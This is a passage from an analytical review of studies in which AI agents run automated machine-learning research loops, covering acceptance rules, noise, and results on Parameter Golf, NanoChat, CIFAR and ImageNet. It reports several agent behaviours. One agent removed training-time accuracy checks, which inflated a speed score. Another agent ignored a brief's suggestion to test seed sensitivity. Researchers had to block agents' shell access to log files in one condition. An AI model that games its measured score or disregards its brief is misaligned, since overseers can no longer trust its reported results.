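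*Re-measuring the incumbent* can correct a best score that was partly luck. Otherwise that score sets too high a bar, and the loop may reject real improvements for a long time. Each re-measurement takes another run. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a loop that reruns the challenger instead. The loop accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, and accepts a smaller one only if a second run with a new seed also beats the incumbent. It estimates the noise from these pairs of runs, so it needs no separate calibration experiments.

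If the champion's own score comes from a single run, the second run only lowers the chance of accepting a worthless change from one half, under the plain keep-or-discard rule, to one third. Among three runs of identical code, the champion's is the worst a third of the time, and the change then passes.

Requiring a *minimum improvement* takes less compute, but it rejects small real gains that might have added up. In Parameter Golf, late changes took the score from 1.072251 to 1.072246 and then to 1.072210. A threshold of 0.0001 would have rejected both, probably correctly. But in Hu and Tang's experiments, a strict significance test gave up 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with another on the same task. None of the acceptance rules they tested beat the greedy rule over whole runs.

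That is a good reason to let the loop stay greedy and take the reported result from an *untouched final test set*. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions never used for selection. This took a tenth as much computation as the search with 16 questions, removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Reliably detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The test set's scores also have to stay out of the lineage, because the set becomes part of the search once agents use those scores to choose their next change.

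## Evidence from 1,797 logged trials

Each of the three main runs at Carnegie Mellon ended with a better score than the public recipe it started from. Ning and colleagues published the results in May 2026. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

| Task | Main limits | Measure | Trials | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 16 MB for code and model; ten minutes to train and ten to evaluate on eight H100s | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
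| NanoChat-D12 | 90 minutes of training on eight H100s | CORE (higher is better) | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Average accuracy of at least 96% over ten seeds | Seconds (lower is better) | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% |

The other 600 trials come from three control runs of 200 trials each on Parameter Golf. Across the main runs, the agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials: 36 on Parameter Golf, five on NanoChat and four on CIFAR-10.

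The three percentages are hard to compare. CORE is the 22-test score from nanochat's leaderboard. It is scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, according to Mintlify's *core metric*, a page of nanochat documentation. The NanoChat model's score rose from about 0.16 to 0.22, while GPT-2 scored 0.2565. The 38.7% gain looks large partly because the starting score was low.

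In Parameter Golf the agents had much less room to improve. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed more than 2,000 submissions to the contest and found that the verified record fell from 1.2244 bits per byte to 1.058 in 43 days. The Carnegie Mellon agents started at 1.0810, after contestants had made 86% of that improvement.

### An idea that was 2,056 bytes too large

The model in the Parameter Golf recipe keeps learning during evaluation, a technique called test-time training. It predicts the evaluation text in chunks and trains on each chunk only after its predictions for that chunk have been scored. Contestants call this order "score-first", and the rules permit it because the model never trains on text it has yet to predict.

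In trial 587, an agent added a *z-loss* to these test-time updates. A language model produces a raw number for every possible next token. To get probabilities, it takes the exponential of each number and divides it by *Z*, the sum of all the exponentials. A z-loss adds a small penalty proportional to (log *Z*)², which discourages the raw numbers from drifting towards extremes. The technique is known from ordinary training, but the agent used it only during the test-time updates, so it took no time from the ten minutes of training. The trial scored 1.072431, but the code and compressed model together exceeded the contest's size limit by 2,056 bytes, so the score did not count.

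The log recorded both the score and the exact number of bytes over the limit. In trial 596, an agent kept the z-loss and saved the needed bytes by shrinking the source code instead of compressing the model further. The new version was 15,995,930 bytes, 4,070 under the limit, and scored 1.072251. Changes to the evaluation step in trial 746 and the optimizer in trial 750 brought the score to its final value of 1.072210.

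This is good evidence that agents can read a recorded failure and fix it, but much weaker evidence that the z-loss improves the model. Trials 587 and 596 use the same idea, and their scores differ by 0.00018. For comparison, a GitHub contest entry that improved on the same 1.0810 record had a standard deviation of 0.00043 over three seeds, according to its description.

Most of the gain came long before this episode. The first 200 of the 900 trials produced 89% of the total improvement, bringing the best score to 1.0731.

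### The Parameter Golf baseline and the public record

The starting score of 1.0810 is an average of three runs from the contest's leaderboard. Ning and colleagues re-measured the starting recipes only for the other two tasks. On CIFAR-10, they measured 26.36 seconds, compared with the published 27.30. Using the published time would have raised the reported speedup from 4.6% to 7.9%.

Public scores can also overstate performance. Prime Intellect started its agents from a speedrun entry that the leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 training steps, but the entry passed the company's own verification rule only at 3,290. The error in Parameter Golf could therefore be in either direction. Running the starting recipe locally would have taken about 20 minutes on eight H100s, very little compared with 900 trials.

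To set a record in the contest, a new entry had to beat the best score by 0.005 nats, which Mintlify converts to roughly 0.0072 bits per byte, with enough runs to show the improvement at *p* < 0.01. The agents' total gain of 0.0088 is larger than that margin. But each trial was a single training run, and the final recipe was the best-scoring of hundreds, so its score alone could not meet the significance requirement.

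The agents' recipe was also behind the public record when they found it. A sample prompt from the Carnegie Mellon search is dated 22 April 2026 and shows a best score of 1.0768. Paudel and Sheshappanavar put the public record at about 1.064 by around that date, and at 1.058 when the contest closed on 30 April. Starting from 1.0810, the contestants lowered the score by about 0.023 and the agents by 0.0088, or 38% as much.

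That comparison is not between agents and unaided people, because the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. More than 1,000 people took part, with a million dollars of sponsored computing, and they could copy one another's successes daily. The closed search still got more than a third as far in a few days, which is a useful result, but the public record shows many improvements that its agents did not find.

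One of them may have been *n-gram* prediction, an old technique that predicts the next piece of text by counting what followed the same short sequence before. The agents' final recipe doesn't use it. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that those using one form of n-gram prediction scored 0.080 better on average than the rest, by far the largest difference for any technique. Their analysis is observational, and contestants reported most of the scores themselves, so the true effect could be much smaller.

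### Unused training time in NanoChat

The study's largest gain began with a speed problem. In a language model, *attention* lets each token draw on earlier tokens. Nanochat's standard recipe repeats a pattern of layers called SSSL, where attention covers half the context in an S layer and all of it in an L layer. The S layers should save time, but only if the graphics processor has a *kernel* (a low-level routine) that can skip the text they don't cover. On the Carnegie Mellon machines, the S layers used a slow fallback.

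In trial 007, an agent switched all 12 layers to L, which gave each layer more text to attend to. Training still became faster overall because every layer could use a fast kernel. The score rose a little. Later agents saw the spare time in the log and used it to train on more text. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Trial | Change | CORE afterwards | Share of total gain |
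|---|---|---|---|
| 007 | Full attention in all layers | 0.1695 | 12% |
| 020 | More training text | 0.2029 | 53% |
| 024 and 025 | Still more training text | 0.2241 | 34% |
| 156 | A learned bias for each word in the vocabulary | 0.2244 | 0.5% |

About 87% of the gain therefore followed from training for longer. The agents did this by raising a single setting, the ratio of training tokens to model parameters, from 12 to 100 and then to 130. (One passage in Ning and colleagues' appendix describes these numbers as proportions for three stages of training, but their trial-by-trial account fits successive values of the setting much better.)

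With the faster kernel, the starting recipe's training length filled less than a tenth of the 90-minute limit. For a fixed model, training time grows in proportion to the amount of text, so if a ratio of 130 fits into 90 minutes, the original ratio of 12 takes at most about eight minutes at the same speed. nanochat's documentation gives about five minutes for a 12-layer run on eight GPUs.

The old kernel was slower, but it would have to be about eleven times slower for the starting recipe to fill the 90 minutes, which seems unlikely. The agents could probably have achieved much of the gain by raising the ratio without changing the attention layers, although the faster kernel let them go further.

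Karpathy, nanochat's designer, had a reason for the low starting ratio. In his notes to the project's leaderboard, he explains that a ratio of 10.5 gives the best model for a given amount of computation, according to his scaling measurements. That advice assumes that someone with more time will train a larger model. He used ratios between 8.25 and 12 in his record runs, and his 24-layer model reached an average CORE of 0.2690 in 108 minutes on eight H100s, though with a different software set-up. The Carnegie Mellon task combined a small model with a time limit that suited a much larger one. Anyone who noticed this could have raised the ratio before the search began, which would have made the 38.7% far smaller.

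The kernel problem was also specific to the local setup. There would have been little to fix on a machine with FlashAttention 3, a library that handles the short layers efficiently. A copy of nanochat's training script hosted on Hugging Face, *base_train.py*, detects an H100 and uses the library. If the library is missing, the script prints a warning that "your GPU utilization will be terrible" and recommends the L pattern. Mintlify's nanochat guide gives the same advice. If the version at Carnegie Mellon printed that warning, the agent could have read the solution in its own training log.

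The smallest changes in the table may be noise. Karpathy ran one 24-layer recipe seven times and got CORE scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. If a 12-layer model varies by a similar amount, the 0.0003 change from the learned bias is too small to distinguish from noise, and even the 0.0077 change from trial 007 could be chance. The gains from more text are too large to be chance.

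The episode still has some value as evidence about agents. Over several trials, with no person choosing any of the steps, they found a bottleneck, removed it, recognized that time was now available, and used it well. An engineer who did the same on a badly configured machine would have done good work. But the discovery is about one installation and one time limit, and hardly about how to train language models.

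### Less checking and less training on CIFAR-10

The starting script for CIFAR-10 measured accuracy after every pass through the training images but only logged the result. In trial 007, an agent removed most of these checks because the outside evaluator measured the final accuracy. In trials 008 and 030, agents cut more overhead and shortened the training. The agents eventually reduced the number of passes from 45 to 42 and raised the peak learning rate to 11, so that the network changed more in each pass.

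This brought trial 060 to 25.1650 seconds, but the trial just missed the required accuracy. In trial 070, an agent halved the warm-up and changed nothing else, so that training spent more of its time at a high learning rate. The recipe then ran in 25.1464 seconds and passed by the narrow margin discussed earlier. The agent's reasoning was sensible, but the two accuracy scores are too close to show that the change helped.

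Some of the speedup comes from skipping the checks, which shortens the run without changing how the network learns. A researcher who wanted to watch the training would have to put them back. The totals do not show how much of the 1.21 seconds saved came from this. Running three fewer passes out of 45 would cut 6.7% from any work that grows with the length of training. That is more than the total measured saving of 4.59%, so a considerable part of the 26 seconds must go to work that takes the same time however long the training runs.

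The agents' bolder ideas mostly failed here. They tried wider and shallower networks, removed layers, and rewrote the small proxy model that the recipe uses during training. The resulting runs were often fast but usually missed the accuracy requirement.

### Specialists, identical agents, a lone agent and no shared log

Ning and colleagues used control runs to test whether the way people organized the agents made a difference. They ran all the controls on Parameter Golf from the same starting recipe and compared them with the first 200 trials of the main run.

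| Organization | Best score | Kept trials | Effective number of ideas | Share of trials in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared log | 1.073142 | 16 | 134.8 | 3.5% |
| Ten agents with identical prompts and a shared log | 1.074495 | 10 | 41.1 | 12.0% |
| One agent | 1.075384 | 14 | 61.9 | 17.5% |
| Ten specialists without a shared log | 1.077413 | 3 | 121.7 | 2.5% |

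The researchers counted ideas by grouping trials whose written hypotheses used similar words. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the trials falls into group *i*, the effective number of ideas is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). It would be 200 if every trial were in its own group and 1 if all were in the same group. Because the measure depends on vocabulary, it partly reflects the prompts. A tokenizer specialist and an optimizer specialist will use different words whether or not their ideas are good.

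Variety alone was not enough to keep improving the recipe. The specialists without a log had almost as many distinct ideas as those with one, but they improved the recipe only three times, and none of the 125 trials they submitted after trial 75 produced a valid improvement. The lone agent had too little variety, with 35 of its 200 trials in one group, most of them the repeated crashes described earlier.

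Without the log, the agents still saw the best score and had the code that produced it, but they no longer saw earlier hypotheses, failures, crash messages, the list of top results or the summary of what the search had learned. The researchers also had to block shell commands that opened the log files, because 58% of the commands they could analyse in the main run did so. The agents evidently found the log useful, but the experiment can't show which part of it helped, because the researchers removed these things together.

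Ning and colleagues suggest that the most useful information in the log may have been that the recipe already took nearly all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation. Agents that did not know this kept proposing changes that made it slower. 61.5% of trials exceeded the limit without the log, compared with 19.0% when agents had it.

But the ten identical agents also had the log, and 59.0% of their trials exceeded the same limit, so the log alone can't explain the specialists' low rate. The researchers say specialization also made agents more careful about limits. The explanation may be simpler, since many specialists had jobs, such as changing the optimizer, that rarely affect evaluation time.

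Slower machines are another possible cause. The sample prompts for the specialists with and without the log are dated 22 April and 1 May. If the computers ran slightly slower on the later date, a recipe close to the limit would exceed it more often, regardless of what the agents proposed. Running the unchanged starting recipe a few times alongside each control would show whether the machines had slowed.

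The specialists' lead over the identical agents may come mainly from losing fewer trials to overruns. Among trials that stayed within the evaluation limit, the specialists kept 16 of 162 (9.9%) and the identical agents kept 10 of 82 (12.2%), so the identical agents were at least as successful per usable trial.

Over the full 900 trials, 32 of the 33 kept trials with a traceable parent built on another specialist's code. This is also weaker evidence for teamwork than it seems, because with ten specialists submitting about equally often, roughly 90% of trials would start from someone else's code even if the choice were random. The figure for all trials, kept or not, was 87%.

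Each row of the table describes a single search. The 200 trials within it are not independent, because each one starts from code that earlier trials produced, and a lucky find in the first hour can change everything after it. The sample size for comparing organizations is therefore one per condition. A log like this can establish that something happened, for example that agents turned a rejected trial into a valid one or that a lone agent got stuck, but it can't be used to estimate how often either would happen again.

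The advantage of the shared log is still fairly convincing. Specialists with and without it differed by 0.0043, ten times the seed variation of the GitHub entry, and those with it made 16 improvements against three. The order of the other conditions is much less certain, because adjacent conditions differ by only about 0.001 and nobody knows how much two identical searches would differ. The closest thing to a repetition is an earlier pair of 91-trial runs, in which specialists made seven improvements and a lone agent made three, but Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the software and prompts also differed between those runs.

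Repeating the search would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. By the researchers' upper limits, a 200-trial run takes at most about 530 H100-hours, and all 1,500 Parameter Golf trials together took at most 4,000. The last 700 trials of the main run account for nearly half of that total but produced a ninth of the gain. Stopping the main run at 200 trials would have freed enough compute for three more searches of that length.

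### What counted as an architecture change

Ning and colleagues stress that the agents did more than tune numerical settings. In what they call a strict audit, they counted 157 of the 1,197 main-run submissions (13.1%) in the architecture domain, which covers changes to the model's structure. Their examples include new attention layouts, extra connections between distant layers and a training objective that predicts two tokens at a time.

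The figure of 157 counts attempts, including failed ones, and may depend largely on how people divided the work. One specialist in ten worked on architecture in Parameter Golf, and one in five did in each of the other tasks. Given the published range of trials per specialist, the architecture specialists must have submitted between 135 and 162 trials in total, so 157 is about what the division of labour alone would produce.

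Architecture changes contributed less to the results than this share suggests. The architecture specialist made no improvements on CIFAR-10 and only one in NanoChat, the learned bias, which gained 0.0003. Structural changes mattered more in Parameter Golf, where the final recipe includes three small ones. But the optimizer, test-time training and compression specialists each made five of the 36 improvements there.

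### Known techniques in new combinations

Ning and colleagues conclude that the agents combined, transferred and repaired known techniques. They found no "paradigm-level architecture invention". Their example of such an invention is a replacement for the original Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

The contest's public history supports the first part of this conclusion and suggests that the agents inherited even more than the study's summary implies. The summary lists score-first test-time training (TTT) among the main components the agents developed, but the starting record already had the technique in its title. CodeSOTA, a public registry of benchmark results, lists that record as *SP8192 + 3-Layer Recurrence + Parallel Residuals + Legal TTT*. The agents' addition was the z-loss.

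The agents' changes to compression also had precedents in earlier contest entries. GPTQ stores a model's weights in fewer bits while changing its outputs as little as possible. The study credits the agents with rewriting this step to use a fuller measure of how sensitive the outputs are to each weight (the "full Hessian") and to clip extreme weights according to their standard deviation. But OpenAI credits earlier contestants with getting full-Hessian GPTQ to work, and CodeSOTA's *Clickable claim · C-PG-1394* (2026) records an entry from 5 April that already clipped weights by standard deviation.

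| Part of the final recipe | Already public | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | In the starting record | Added a z-loss to its updates |
| Compression | Both main ideas in earlier entries | Brought them into their version of the recipe |
| Layers that run several times | In the starting record | Scaled down each pass, dividing by the square root of the number of loops plus one |
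| Strength of attention queries | One adjustable gain in the starting record | Used separate gains for the parts with and without position information |
| Gate on each attention head's output | In 38 contest entries by the end | Added one |

Some of these additions, most likely the separate gains and the restricted z-loss, could be new in a small way. Ning and colleagues don't claim that they are, and checking would require a search through the literature and some 2,000 contest submissions.

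Agents also carried ideas between tasks. In NanoChat, one agent tried a "bigram hash embedding", which gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens. OpenAI says a contestant introduced this feature and another to Parameter Golf "from scratch". The feature did not improve NanoChat enough for the agents to keep it, but trying it was a clear case of transfer, whether the agent learned of it through web search, from its background files or in training.

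The agents' failure to produce a replacement for the Transformer is weak evidence of a difference between agents and people, because the contest's thousand participants did not produce one either. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the record improved less through new architectures than through additions such as n-gram prediction and test-time training, and OpenAI describes many of the entries as small changes to existing top scorers.

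The contest offers a more useful standard. OpenAI singled out a few entries for new modelling or data ideas. One was a tokenizer that records capital letters as separate symbols, so the model doesn't have to learn "The" and "the" as unrelated words. Another contestant was the first to make repeated layers work well enough for the leaderboard. These inventions are much less important than the Transformer, but other contestants adopted them widely. Ning and colleagues' account of the 1,197 trials contains nothing with a comparable effect on the field, though a search that ran in private for a few days had little chance to influence anyone.

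The set-up also made larger inventions unlikely. A new design had to beat a heavily tuned recipe in its first short training run, or the keep-or-discard rule would reject it. The agents could build on a trial that was not the current best, so the search was less greedy than Karpathy's, but they could not give a promising design a longer run. They also started from a strong recipe and were told to look for ideas on the web. Under these conditions, a capable inventor might well have produced a similar log, so the absence of a major invention is only weak evidence about what Claude Opus 4.7 could have found with more time and a less heavily tuned starting recipe.

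## Evidence from runs lasting weeks

The Carnegie Mellon searches lasted days. Over several weeks, an agent can use up the easy improvements, get stuck, and carry old settings into new conditions. Only a long log records what it does then. The most detailed such log comes from the University College Dublin study of August 2026, in which people intervened nine times. In that study, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks to test roughly 100 hypotheses, one at a time. The median training run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

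The network could use attention only between channels, so it had to use convolutions to combine information from neighbouring positions. The researchers chose this problem partly because a language model will have been trained on far more text about spatial attention, the usual kind in vision transformers, than about channel attention, so some of its predictions would probably be wrong.

### Fast gains, then a plateau

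The first 42 hypotheses used CIFAR-10 and fell into three stretches.

| Stretch | Hypotheses | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1–6 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5.71 points |
| Exploitation | 7–13 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0.32 points |
| Saturation | 14–42 | 6 of 29 (21%) | 0.17 points |

The first hypothesis raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%, which is 79.5% of the agent's total gain on that dataset. It added a feed-forward layer, a small network that further processes the output of attention, to every attention block. Nearly all transformers have this layer, so the large gain mostly reflects how weak the starting model was. The agent made the change through a configuration setting without writing new code, so the option was probably already in the program. The later work looks more significant when measured by errors, since it reduced the share of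 misclassified images from 8.92% to 3.41%.

The plateau may have been even flatter than the table suggests. One of the agent's six accepted changes, switching off two methods that blend training images together, gained 0.68 points. Each of the other five gained between 0.01 and 0.13 points. Jordan measured a seed noise of about 0.12 points on other CIFAR-10 recipes, and if the noise here was similar, single runs could not show that any of the five helped. By the formula given earlier, chance alone would produce about 2.7 keeps in the 21 trials after the 0.68-point gain, and the agent kept five. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with new seeds.

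During these 29 trials, the agent always had another plausible setting to try. It did not recognize that changing settings in general had stopped improving the results.

### Access to papers and permission to edit code

People ended the plateau by changing the agent's brief. They gave it access to papers and code repositories, told it to cite a source for each hypothesis or say that the idea was its own extrapolation, and allowed it to change the code. The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5% (2 of 42) to 76% (16 of 21).

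The success rate rose only from 36% to 38%, and, leaving out the first hypothesis, the average accepted change added slightly less than before. But the agent gained 1.49 points in 21 trials, after gaining 0.99 in the previous 29. The largest single gain, 0.60 points, came from attaching an extra classifier partway through the network, which gave earlier layers more direct feedback during training.

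Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the set of actions open to an agent matters most for its productivity over a long run. They acknowledge that several things changed at once, so the gain can't be credited to the papers alone. It is also unclear how the agent had interpreted its permissions. They describe code editing as newly authorized at this point, yet they list it among the agent's tools in the first phase, when the agent made two code changes. If the agent had treated code as mostly off limits until then, the jump to 76% shows little more than that it follows instructions.

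### Settings that reversed on a larger problem

People then moved the agent to CIFAR-100 and allowed a model about four times as large. Three settings the agent had tuned on CIFAR-10 now had the opposite effect.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | Removing it, along with a similar method, gained 0.68 points | A mild version gained 0.77 |
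| Label smoothing (training towards less certain answers) | Removing it gained 0.13 | Restoring it gained 0.30 |
| Drop-path (skipping layers at random in training) | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it lost 0.60 |

The agent had kept the old settings and rechecked them only after people told it to retune. The dataset and the model size changed together, so the comparison can't show which caused the reversals. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but the task stayed the same. A loop that tests ideas on a small model needs to retest them whenever the dataset or the model size changes.

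According to the CIFAR-100 log, the agent discarded an early trial with an accuracy of 84.11%, although the best design of that phase later reached only 83.37% under the standard 100-epoch training (an epoch is one pass through the data). The discarded trial may have trained for longer, but the results table includes no explanation.

In the last phase, on ImageNet-1K, the agent accepted two of 18 hypotheses and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, or 0.26 points. Both accepted changes adapted Linformer, a published method that combines the inputs to attention into a smaller set. The final model had 20% more parameters than the baseline, which may account for some of the gain. People then stopped the programme without training this model for the full 300 epochs. Training the baseline that long had added 1.35 points, about five times the agent's gain.

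### Why a keep-or-discard rule climbs hills

*Hill climbing* is a search that tries a step from its current position and moves only if the step leads upward. It stops at a local peak, where every available step leads down, even if another peak is higher. The keep-or-discard rule works the same way, with the recipe as the position and the score as the height.

In the Dublin loop, each hypothesis could change only one thing, so the agent would discard two changes that each lowered accuracy by 0.1 points alone but raised it by 0.5 points together. The agent also could not keep a second design alongside the current best one.

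Whether a recipe is a local peak also depends on which changes are available. The design at the end of the plateau may have been close to a peak for a search that could only change settings, while new code made other improvements possible. That would explain why the run recovered even though the model stayed the same.

The rule determines which changes survive, but it doesn't force the agent to propose small ones. Safdar and Saadeldin therefore divide the agent's caution between the workflow they imposed and the model's own tendencies. These are their main judgements:

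| Behaviour | Part due to the workflow | Part due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always building on the current champion | Primary | Minor |
| Keeping no parallel designs | Primary | None |
| Preferring settings to structural changes when both were allowed | Moderate | Moderate |
| Retreating to safe ideas after a bold failure | None | Primary |
| Relying on familiar papers | None | Primary |

They offer this as a hypothesis, since they never ran the same agent under a different workflow. The fourth row needs more support than they give it. They do not count the bold failures or define what made a hypothesis bold, and one case in their log fits the claim poorly. On ImageNet, a trial with a different kind of attention lowered accuracy by 14.72 points. The next trial, another structural change, became the agent's first accepted improvement of that phase.

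The clearest example of caution came after the second Linformer change. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next five hypotheses were variations on the same design. They adjusted how far the method condensed the channels or how it selected among them, and all five failed. The sixth used a different mechanism. It crashed at the start and the agent repaired it without help, but accuracy fell by 0.52 points. The agent changed direction too late to show whether doing so would have worked over several attempts.

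### What it rediscovered and what it left alone

Several of the agent's findings matched published results that it had not looked up. It found that deeper networks beat wider ones of the same size, and that removing feed-forward layers seriously hurt performance. Transformers usually split attention into several parallel heads, and more heads are generally better for spatial attention. But the agent tried several heads twice, lost 1.13 and 0.36 points, and went back to one. It reasoned that splitting the spatial information among heads left each with too little to compare channels well.

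That is a good example of an agent following its measurements rather than a familiar convention. Safdar and Saadeldin list the result among findings that were already at least partly established in the literature. They leave open whether such rediscoveries came from the experiments or from the model's training. Some of the other findings rest on differences that noise could explain, such as a 0.16-point gain from a larger convolution.

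The agent neglected sparse and linear attention, and it never tried ensembles, training on progressively harder material or learning from a larger model, all of which the brief suggested. Safdar and Saadeldin call this "success-chasing", because the agent preferred to work near its last accepted change. Its reluctance may have been sensible for sparse and linear attention, which both failed when it finally tried them on ImageNet. It was more damaging that the agent ignored the brief's suggestion to test sensitivity to random seeds, which would have shown how many of the small gains were real.

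### A robot study with and without a researcher's judgement

The Dublin study cannot show what difference human direction made, because it has no comparison run without it. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (August 2026), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attempted that comparison at the California Institute of Technology. Their agents trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles using laser range measurements. Training used one density of obstacles and testing used six. The score is a success rate out of 100 that gives extra weight to the crowded rooms.

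The agents worked in eleven research streams, each with its own starting point. Before each experiment, an agent wrote down what it expected and what result would refute it, and no agent could alter this afterwards. The researchers ran the loop twice. In one version, the agents also consulted *kkanbu*, a record of one researcher's judgement in 54 linked statements, mostly distilled from interviews. When an agent asked a question, the system retrieved the relevant statements and a language model answered in the researcher's voice. Agents asked what to read, which experiment to run, how to probe the results and what to pursue next.

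| | With the judgement record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted, of those completed | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained policy | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best score with a filter added after training | 92.43 | Not tried |
| Experiments that adapted a policy after training | 5 | 0 |

The best trained policy came from the version without the record. After two hypotheses in that stream failed, the agents traced the problem to the expert program whose behaviour the robot was copying, which never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames. They added sidestepping and braking to the expert, generated new demonstrations and retrained the same network, which scored 12.24 points above the stream's starting point. These agents made the kind of change of direction that the Dublin agent had kept putting off, and they did so without a record of human judgement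 to consult.

The record seems to have affected which approaches the agents tried. Only the agents that used it tried changing the robot's behaviour after training, and this produced the highest score, 92.43. A filter that limited the robot's speed when it was on a collision course raised the score of an already trained policy by 4.89 points. The researchers picked the best of five filter settings on the same densities they used for scoring, so this gain is somewhat overstated. However, the record named adaptation after training as one of four routes to search, so adding a sentence about it to the ordinary instructions might have had the same effect.

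Zhang and colleagues also credit the record with carrying lessons between streams. Without it, agents in seven streams separately worked out that the expert was at fault before one stream acted on this. When agents had the record, a failure in one stream influenced the design in another within a day. But the researchers had frozen the record before the run, and it kept no memory between sessions, so the lesson could only have reached it if another agent included the earlier result in its question. A well-kept shared log could also carry lessons between streams.

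Another weakness of the comparison is that a different researcher operated each version, so any effect of the record can't be separated from the operator's skill. A further weakness is that the instructions common to both versions already contained much of the researcher's taste, including a demand for explanations over high scores. The study therefore tests whether a queryable record adds anything to detailed human direction, and it found no advantage in scores.

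### Whether a better workflow could do the same

Experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that an agent stuck on one approach can move past it without human advice. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 13 research and engineering tasks for up to 107 hours, mostly with GPT-5.6-terra. Identical agents stalled at very different scores and kept refining the approach they had chosen early. The researchers then had software split each run into four copies at fixed points. Each copy kept the files but lost the conversation, and the best one continued. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.78 with the same computing budget. In one run, three of the four copies kept the old approach and the fourth switched to a better one.

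Accumulated history may make agents cautious. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash began with edits of around 100 lines, but a single agent was soon changing only a few lines at a time. Over the 30 proposals after one plateau, a single agent gained 1.6% if it carried on, and 4.5% at about half the cost if it started afresh with only its best solution. The Dublin agent had to read its full log at the start of every session, so some of the caution that Safdar and Saadeldin attribute to the model could come from this part of the workflow.

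This seems to conflict with the Carnegie Mellon result that agents do worse without a shared log. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from history in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*. Their controller, running on deepseek-v4-pro, chose after each round whether to refine the best solution or start a new line. It reached 84.63% on CIFAR-100 with the full record, 84.01% with only the last round, and 83.71% with no history. The version with no history also restarted every round from the baseline, so the missing history was not the only difference. The controller read a compact list of what had been tried and how it scored, while coding agents worked from fresh copies of the chosen solution. A short factual record may help an agent choose a direction, while a long conversation full of its own reasoning may keep it on the old one. No experiment has compared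 the two directly.

Rules can also force the change that the Dublin agent wrote about but did not make. Wang and colleagues' software starts a new line of research if three extensions in a row bring no progress and the controller requests a fourth. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), rewording the prompt left the final result unchanged, but an outside program that prevented the agent from stopping made it search further. In one run, the baseline was still the best answer after the extra search.

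More varied proposals can improve the results as well as the search. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran keep-or-discard loops with Claude Opus 4.7 for up to 500 iterations. The edits looked as varied as ever, but the number of distinct ideas behind them fell by 50 to 70%. After 300 iterations, only 44% of the measured gain carried over to separate tests. The researchers then favoured neglected kinds of change, blocked near-repeats and undid changes whose gains failed to carry over. This raised the share to 79% with almost no reduction in the gain measured inside the loop. In their simplest control, they picked edits at random from a list the model had written at the start. The gains inside the loop were smaller, but multiplying each gain by the share that carried over gives 81 to 98% of the ordinary loop's improvement on the separate tests.

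These studies make it likely that much of what people did to get the Dublin agent moving again could be automated. A program can schedule a fresh start, require a new mechanism after ten failures or instruct the agent to read papers. People also made a different kind of decision when they allowed the agent to edit code, moved it to harder data and judged when the results were no longer worth the computing time. In the workflow experiments, people had settled such matters before the start. The Dublin study was also a single run, and no human researcher worked on the same problem with the same budget, so it can't show whether a person would have got past the plateau sooner.

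## Agents compared with conventional search algorithms

Comparing an agent with an older search algorithm is cheaper than comparing it with a human researcher, and the algorithm can attempt the same task repeatedly. In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues used autoresearch to compare agents with older algorithms. Nine methods tuned the same language model of about 50 million parameters. Each method had three runs with different seeds, and each run had 24 hours of training time, enough for nearly 290 full five-minute trials.

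Four of the methods were classical: random search, CMA-ES, TPE and SMAC, which predicts scores with a set of decision trees. They chose values for the 14 settings the researchers had extracted from `train.py`. Another four used a language model, usually Qwen3.5 with 27 billion or 0.8 billion parameters. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, an earlier method that uses the model inside a form of Bayesian optimization. The other two were agents, one that chose values for the same 14 settings and one that could rewrite `train.py` freely. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

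### How CMA-ES and TPE choose the next trial

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) treats each combination of settings as a point in space and draws its guesses from a cloud around a centre:

*x* = *m* + σ · *z*, where *z* is random noise with covariance *C*.

Here *m* is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size and *C* is its shape. After testing a set of guesses, the algorithm moves *m* towards the best ones and stretches the cloud in their directions. It increases σ when successive moves point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. If a larger training batch size helps only with a higher learning rate, the cloud tilts so that later guesses tend to raise both together.

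TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into a small group of good ones and the rest. It then estimates how settings are distributed in each group, as a density ℓ(*x*) for the good trials and *g*(*x*) for the rest. From a set of candidates, it tries the one with the highest ratio ℓ(*x*)/*g*(*x*), which favors settings that are more common among the good trials than among the rest. Neither algorithm uses any information about what a setting such as the learning rate means.

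### The March results

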